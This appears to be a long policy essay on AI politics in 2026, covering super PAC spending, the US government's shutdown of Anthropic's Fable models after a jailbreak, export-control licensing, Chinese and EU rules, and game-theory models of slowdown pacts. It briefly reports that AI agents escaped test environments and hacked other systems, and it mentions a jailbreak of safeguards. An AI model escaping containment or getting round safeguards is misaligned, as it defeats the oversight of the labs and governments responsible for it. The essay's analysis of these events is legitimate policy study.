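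| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

Other counts are lower. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, and ynet reports $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side. The counts probably include different groups and kinds of spending. For example, a tally of congressional seats would leave out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. In both comparisons, though, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

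It had donors besides Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, was backed by technology workers and had raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because he feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence.

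Much of the money on both sides was made in AI or depends on it. A donor who holds Anthropic shares becomes richer as AI spreads, and so can give more to groups that want to restrain it. These financial ties raise the question of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier labs to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. It is a poor example of capture because it applies to Anthropic too and puts no similar burden on small rivals. It could still suit Anthropic better than OpenAI if Anthropic already does more of what it requires.

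### New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in a Manhattan district that Democrats almost always win. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was far from leading the field when Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had helped him. But Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

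Bores, the law's best-known author, lost to Lasher after Leading the Future campaigned against him. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, according to the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda, had co-sponsored the bill that the industry opposed. If the group's aim was to defeat regulation, its spending achieved very little. The result also doesn't show how much the attacks on Bores mattered, because Lasher had the support of the billionaire Michael Bloomberg.

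Mukunda thinks the industry gained in a different way, because every American politician now knows that it will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes, and fear may deter them from opposing it. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used this strategy in 2024. It seems to have worked badly for the AI industry. After the primary, OpenAI staff protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Candidates in both parties also became more willing to criticise the industry.

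### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future had 41 wins, but it had mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. In March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* pointed to Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who had Trump's endorsement. The network spent $747,550 on his primary, and he won it so easily that he avoided a run-off. Public First chose closer races, which partly explains its lower success rate. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

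The industry's only large spending on a competitive race came soon afterwards. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Far larger spending failed too. Elon Musk, who controls the AI lab xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections. About $205 million of it went to Texas, where his Senate candidate lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. But the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Donors on the other side had an easier task. Michael Bloomberg gave $116 million to support Democrats, who won most of the close races.

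Estimates of how much AI itself mattered to voters depend on how the pollster asks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres when asked an open-ended question about their most important issue. In another poll, cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors besides the most important one. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a post-election analysis for the publication Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

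Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Voters who cannot influence a lab's investors can still refuse it a site for a data centre, although this does not stop algorithms from improving.

Winning candidates may also disappoint their funders. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Still, access to legislators helps funders block laws. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these points. In the week of the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to have as many as 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes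 needed. He thought that a strong law would probably pass in early 2027, but Trump would still have to sign it. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says gridlock remains a real possibility.

### Philanthropy for safety research

Wealthy donors funded AI safety long before they funded political campaigns. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round of grants. Anthropic took in roughly that much revenue every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

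Donations can also buy influence inside a lab. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. Some donors are also investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded safety research for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as having close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. These donors have mostly tried to make AI safer while others build it, and several have helped build it, so their donations are poor evidence that wealthy people as a group want to stop AI.

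### Do the rich get the policies they want?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of whose wishes American policy follows. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

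When Gilens and Page put all the groups into one statistical model, the estimated influence of middle-income people was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the interest groups. The views of middle-income people had seemed to matter when considered alone. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. The government adopted only about 43% of the changes that 80% of the public supported.

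Critics doubt that the data can separate the influence of the rich from that of the middle class. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens, and noted that their model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page replied that agreement between the groups is not very reassuring if ordinary people get what they want only when the affluent want it too. Their reply raises a fair point about democracy but doesn't answer the statistical problem.

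Many of the richest donors lost in the 2026 elections, but this doesn't refute the study, which is about which policies governments adopt, not which candidates win. Its affluent citizens are also people at the 90th percentile of income, such as successful lawyers, rather than billionaires. The very rich were divided over AI, so some of them would have won whichever side prevailed.

Congress's next steps will be a better, though imperfect, test of Gilens and Page's view that organised interests usually prevail. In September 2025, Gold reports, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. On Gilens and Page's figures, a new law with that much support would have a little less than an even chance of passing within four years. A strong law passed against the industry's united opposition would count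 against their view, but if Anthropic and wealthy safety donors had campaigned for it, both Gilens and Page and their critics could cite it as support.

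## How governments take control of frontier AI

Unlike investors or donors, a government can forbid a company to sell its product and prosecute it if it does. The Trump administration used an existing law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in a single evening, while donors were still fighting over which laws Congress should pass. But legislators wrote most of the laws that give governments such powers for other purposes, so a government's control over a lab depends partly on how well an old law applies to AI.

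### The instruments and their limits

Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. They suit chips, which inspectors can count and trace. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That makes them a poor fit for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are already public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks the controls can still help with such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

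Governments also buy AI, so they can write conditions into contracts and drop suppliers that refuse them. A lab with plenty of other customers can afford to lose the contract, unless the government presses those customers to drop the lab too.

Testing a model before release gives officials a chance to find dangers before criminals or enemies can use them. Testing takes expertise, and the United States funds little of it. The Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent head.

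Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the government permits it. An American president can't create such a system alone. Just Security argues that courts would immediately frustrate any permit scheme that lacks plausible backing in a statute. Free-speech law may be another obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

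Emergency powers are faster. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require companies to build an off switch into their systems. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill.

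Finally, a government can own part of a company. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and a Chinese state fund got a board seat with its 1% stake in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. But owning shares doesn't oblige employees to stay, and a government that seized a lab might face a staff revolt like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI.

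### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted contract terms that would let it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk for its contractors. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

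OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic went to court, and the case was still open in July. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* writes that a federal judge found a government action, apparently this one, was probably illegal retaliation for speech. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which had many other customers, but a smaller lab that depended on defence work might have had to give in.

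### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The White House then drafted an order on testing such models, and some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. He said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's early access period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

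The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. Intelligence and other agencies create a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
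4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and under a separate clause the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. The test covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had announced the release to the government several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

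Two days later Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials. Amazon's involvement puzzled people because it is a major investor in Anthropic, though according to one account, the government had asked it for feedback. In the early afternoon of 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, but Anthropic did not comply.

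At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

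The government's reasons came out over the following days, mostly through interviews and social media. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a serious flaw, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. A senior official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic responded that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

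Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other models could find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the most serious example in Amazon's report, which was code for exploiting one flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter. Officials may have had secret evidence, but nothing they made public shows that Fable was more dangerous than models already on sale.

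The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Within four weeks of the government inviting labs to cooperate, Anthropic had also promised officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to its most capable models.

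### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Export law lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and more plausible than the one behind the Pentagon's label.

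The difficulty is deciding what counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This would plainly apply to a foreign engineer who receives a model's weights. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

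The department could reply that a model's answers give away the technology. In distillation, a rival lab asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay persuasively responds that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules exempt finished programs from this kind of control. Rozenshtein suggests that the department might instead treat particular answers as controlled information if they would help someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

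A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. A doubtful legal basis for such controls protects a lab only if the lab can endure a lawsuit while its best product is switched off.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

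Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he argues that the steps together created this system, though no single step did. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same view by late June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Perhaps the best evidence comes from a government official, who told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release.

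The administration can answer that its order rules out mandatory licensing, that it has used export controls against one company's models, and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. The last point is weak because OpenAI agreed while Fable was still off the market.

"Licensing" therefore seems a fair name for what frontier labs faced in the summer of 2026, though there are only two cases. Ordinary licensing also gives an applicant published standards, a deadline and a way to appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long included published technical thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but has not published it. In November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to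 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner lists some of what outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating lab may still share models with foreign governments.

Without published rules, much depends on what the president wants. In September, Trump rejected the labs' calls for a slowdown and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The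 administration has decided who may use finished models and when, but it has shown no wish to slow the training of new ones.

### What Amodei asked for

Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for the government to have the power to block a model. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator inspects before they may carry passengers. He wants independent experts to test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers:

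- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The power would cover only those four dangers and would come with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He adds that governments may need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble the material for nuclear weapons more than it resembles aircraft.

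Amodei also wants to limit the state. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk to analyse with AI. He fears that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the technology. These proposals concern the same issues as his dispute with the Pentagon, so he was asking Congress to legislate on matters that Anthropic had failed to settle by contract.

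Amodei's plan, like New York's RAISE Act, would bind Anthropic and spare small developers, which counts against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is using fear of AI to capture its regulators. The compute threshold is a practical weakness. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic imply that a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, or define the models by what they can do.

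### China

The Chinese government already has the kind of power that Washington improvised in June. The James Madison Institute describes it as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may tell them. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The chatbot's output must also respect "core socialist values". The rules exempt AI that a company or university develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

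Meanwhile, the Chinese government promotes AI development. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has put large sums into chip making. The combination resembles Coşgel and colleagues' account of Ottoman policy. One measure probably did slow Chinese labs. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China. The motive was most likely to make them buy Chinese chips, which Washington could not cut off.

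China's official language on AI risk changed in November 2026. On the 3rd, the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

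The party may be sincere, since its own rule would be at risk too. But the essay is about global governance, and a country whose models trail America's by some months would give up less in a worldwide slowdown than America would. Publishing an essay also commits the party to very little.

So far, the party has sped up AI development to gain power and restricted some uses of AI to protect its rule. There is little sign that it has slowed frontier research out of fear of its citizens or of AI itself. The new law will be better evidence than the essay of whether fear of losing control has begun to shape policy. Limits on how companies train powerful models or use them internally would show that it has, while a law covering only services for the public would extend the approach of 2023.

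### The European Union

The EU has the clearest published powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

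The first test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can punish a lab for what it sells in Europe but not for what its models do before release, when these incidents happened.

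### Governments against one another

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users, including hospitals and researchers, still lost access when the US government cut off foreigners. Nolan quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. American export rules keep advanced chips from China, and China has told its companies to do without some of the chips they could still buy. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would share chips among themselves and deny them to everyone else, hoping that other countries would eventually join.

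These governments have acted separately, and often at one another's expense. Their actions can also intensify the competition that makes each of them reluctant to slow down. After the June shutdown, politicians in Paris and London called for AI of their own rather than a say in how Washington tests its models.

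## Why rivals' agreements to slow down hold or break

European governments that want AI of their own might be safer if every country slowed down together. But each country would bear all the disadvantages of its own restraint and get only a share of the benefit, so each would prefer that the others slow down. The economist Mancur Olson concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups solve this kind of problem much more easily than large ones.

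### Why small groups organise more easily

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs 20 and wins benefits worth 100, which all firms in an industry share equally whether or not they helped pay. With four firms, each gets 25, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With a hundred firms, each gets 1, and a firm that contributes 0.2 adds 1 to the total benefit but gets back only 0.01, so it leaves the campaign to others. Olson added that members of a small group can see who isn't contributing. Large groups usually need a separate reward or penalty to get members to contribute, such as a rule that only union members may work in a factory.

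Only a few labs train frontier AI, and two countries lead. By Olson's reasoning, these labs and countries should find it easier to agree than the thousands of companies that use the models. But Olson also observed that when competitors agree to produce less, a firm that stays out gains from the others' restraint. The agreement therefore needs nearly every firm, and the last one to join can demand large concessions.

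### When keeping a pact pays

Members also have to keep the pact once they have joined. Game theorists model this as a game that the same players repeat, in which each member compares what it would get by keeping the pact with what it would get by cheating. Five numbers matter:

- *c* is what a member gets in each period while everyone keeps the pact.
- *d* is what a cheat gets in each period until the others notice.
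- *k* is the number of periods they take to notice.
- *p* is what a member gets in each period after the pact collapses.
- δ is patience, the weight a member puts on next period's payoff compared with this period's. It lies between 0 and 1.

Keeping the pact for good is worth c/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings d for k periods and p ever after, which adds up to (d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

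δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

With the invented values c = 3, d = 5 and p = 2, a member with a patience (δ) of 0.7 can expect 10 from keeping the pact. Breaking it is worth about 9.7 if the others notice after one period and 14.3 if they notice after four, so this member would keep the pact only if the others can detect a breach quickly. For the pact to hold, δ must be at least 0.67 when detection takes one period and at least 0.90 when it takes four.

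The number of members matters here too. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the standard reasoning for firms that fix prices. A firm that undercuts the others can briefly take the whole market's profit, while a loyal firm gets only its share. Suppose the gain from cheating lasts one period and competition then wipes out all profit. For the agreement to hold between two equal firms, each must value next period's profit at least 50% as much as this period's. With five firms the minimum is 80%, and with ten it is 90%.

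### A decisive lead and a shared disaster

A firm that cheats on a price agreement soon faces competition again. A lab or state that cheated its way to superintelligence might not, because it could gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to stop all rivals from catching up. Let w be the chance that this happens and the cheat keeps d for good. The right-hand side of the condition is then divided by (1 − w), which gives these thresholds for δ:

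| Periods until rivals notice | No chance of a decisive lead | w = 1/5 | w = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | None is enough |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | None is enough |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.98 | None is enough |

At w = 1/3 the right-hand side reaches 1, so no amount of patience can sustain the pact, and in the model neither can faster detection. In practice faster detection would probably help, because a cheat with a one-month head start is less likely to gain a decisive lead than one with a year's.

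Breaking the pact might also end in disaster for the member that breaks it. Let r be the chance that breaking it leaves everyone with nothing, so that both payoffs of breaking, d and p, are multiplied by (1 − r). If w is 1/2, a very patient member expects an average of 3 per period from keeping the pact and 3.5 from breaking it, before allowing for disaster. Once r exceeds about 14%, breaking the pact yields less than keeping it, so the member keeps it. Above 40%, even a member who cares only about the present keeps it. As in the earlier example of two rival states, leaders act on the risk they believe exists.

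A pact may also fail because its members expect it to end soon. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, explain why a pact with a known last round unravels. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone cheats then. Countries then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the researchers give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round and ending the game. They find that countries keep a pact more easily when that chance is low, which suggests that an agreement would be easier to keep years before superintelligence than months before. But their model assumes the chance is the same whether or not countries race. If slowing down also delays AGI, a pact makes more future rounds likely, which gives its members more reason to keep it.

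### Miller's two arguments

The economist James Miller thought rivals would race even if they understood the danger. In his book *Singularity Rising*, which *Elites and AI* quotes, he imagines that the American and Chinese militaries can each build superhuman AI quickly or slowly. Going slowly makes it less likely that the AI will destroy humanity. But if America expects China to go slowly, it may go fast to improve its chance of being first. If it expects China to go fast, it will go fast rather than let China win. China reasons the same way, so both go fast, although both would be better off if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a column for Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu applied the same idea to the labs' 2026 call for a slowdown.

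Miller also argues that the danger of superhuman AI makes companies more likely to build it, because private investors can ignore the outcomes in which the world ends. He imagines a racehorse whose odds of winning look too poor to justify a bet, until a gambler learns that the world will end if she loses. The gambler then bets everything, because losing the money won't matter if the world ends. Suppose the horse has one chance in ten of winning and pays five times the stake. A stake of 1 brings back 0.5 on average, which is normally a bad bet, but it brings back 5 in the only future in which money still matters.

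The racehorse argument works for a small investor but not for a founder. In the story, the world's fate depends on the horse, and the bet doesn't affect the race. Someone who buys a few shares in a large AI company is in almost the same position. But a founder who decides whether a project goes ahead also decides whether the dangerous race happens at all, and he could lose his life as well as his money. The argument explains why investors might keep funding a project they think could kill them, but it gives the people in charge much less reason to continue.

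Miller's first argument depends on how large the danger is. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but didn't explain why. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world, but nobody profits if AI escapes human control and kills everyone. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this makes the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They add that the beliefs that make racing attractive, such as that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing could provoke a war between great powers.

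Abraham and colleagues give a rule for telling the two games apart. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of coming first that a country gains by rushing, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second, is larger than the harm that rushing does to everyone. If the product is smaller than the harm, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both countries rush and one in which neither does. For example, if rushing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70% and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, the dividing line is a shared harm of 16.

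The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that whether rivals prefer a mutual pause depends on the risk of losing control. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers a mutual pause to building alone once that risk exceeds 10%. According to the essay, the hard part is then assuring each side that the other will comply.

The essay's payoffs can be used to calculate how sure each side must be that its rival will pause. In this calculation, winning is worth 1, losing −1, disaster −9 and a mutual pause 0, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. At a disaster risk of 12%, a side should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will. At 20%, it need be only 44% sure, or about 55% if losing is worth −2. Greater fear of losing therefore makes each side harder to reassure, but doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.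 This partly supports an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay criticises. He argued in 2024 that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently, and that any arms control agreement near superintelligence would therefore be extremely unstable.

### Racing with and without information about rivals

Miller's countries choose only between fast and slow. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model works as follows:

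1. Chance gives each of n teams a level of skill between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, builds the AI first.
4. The AI is a success with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

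Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so it also loses ε/n through the extra risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Putting some numbers into them gives these chances of disaster:

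| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information about skill usually make disaster more likely. A leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. Teams that know no one's skill, including their own, lack these reasons to take risks and are always the safest in the model. The last row shows, however, that when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's skill are safer than teams that know only their own.

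This is compatible with the repeated game, in which a pact lasts only if members can see what the others are doing, because the two models concern different information. Members of a pact need evidence of whether rivals are obeying the rules, such as how many chips they are using for training, while the danger in the race comes from knowing how good a rival's AI is. Inspectors could report whether each member is complying without revealing how good its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model can't make agreements or decide not to build, so the model describes what happens without a pact.

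### Szilard's attempt to withhold fission research

In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, feared that uranium fission would lead to a German bomb. He proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships still submit their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

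Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how close Leo Szilard came to getting nuclear physicists to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish to delay the group's papers. A Washington laboratory promised to withhold future results, two prominent British physicists offered support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Szilard and his allies also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Only Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had not joined.

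Cheating would have been easy to detect because it meant publishing, and the dated manuscripts reduced the temptation to cheat. But nobody can take back a published result, and Joliot's team had already announced in March that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the exact number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to give in because they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs.

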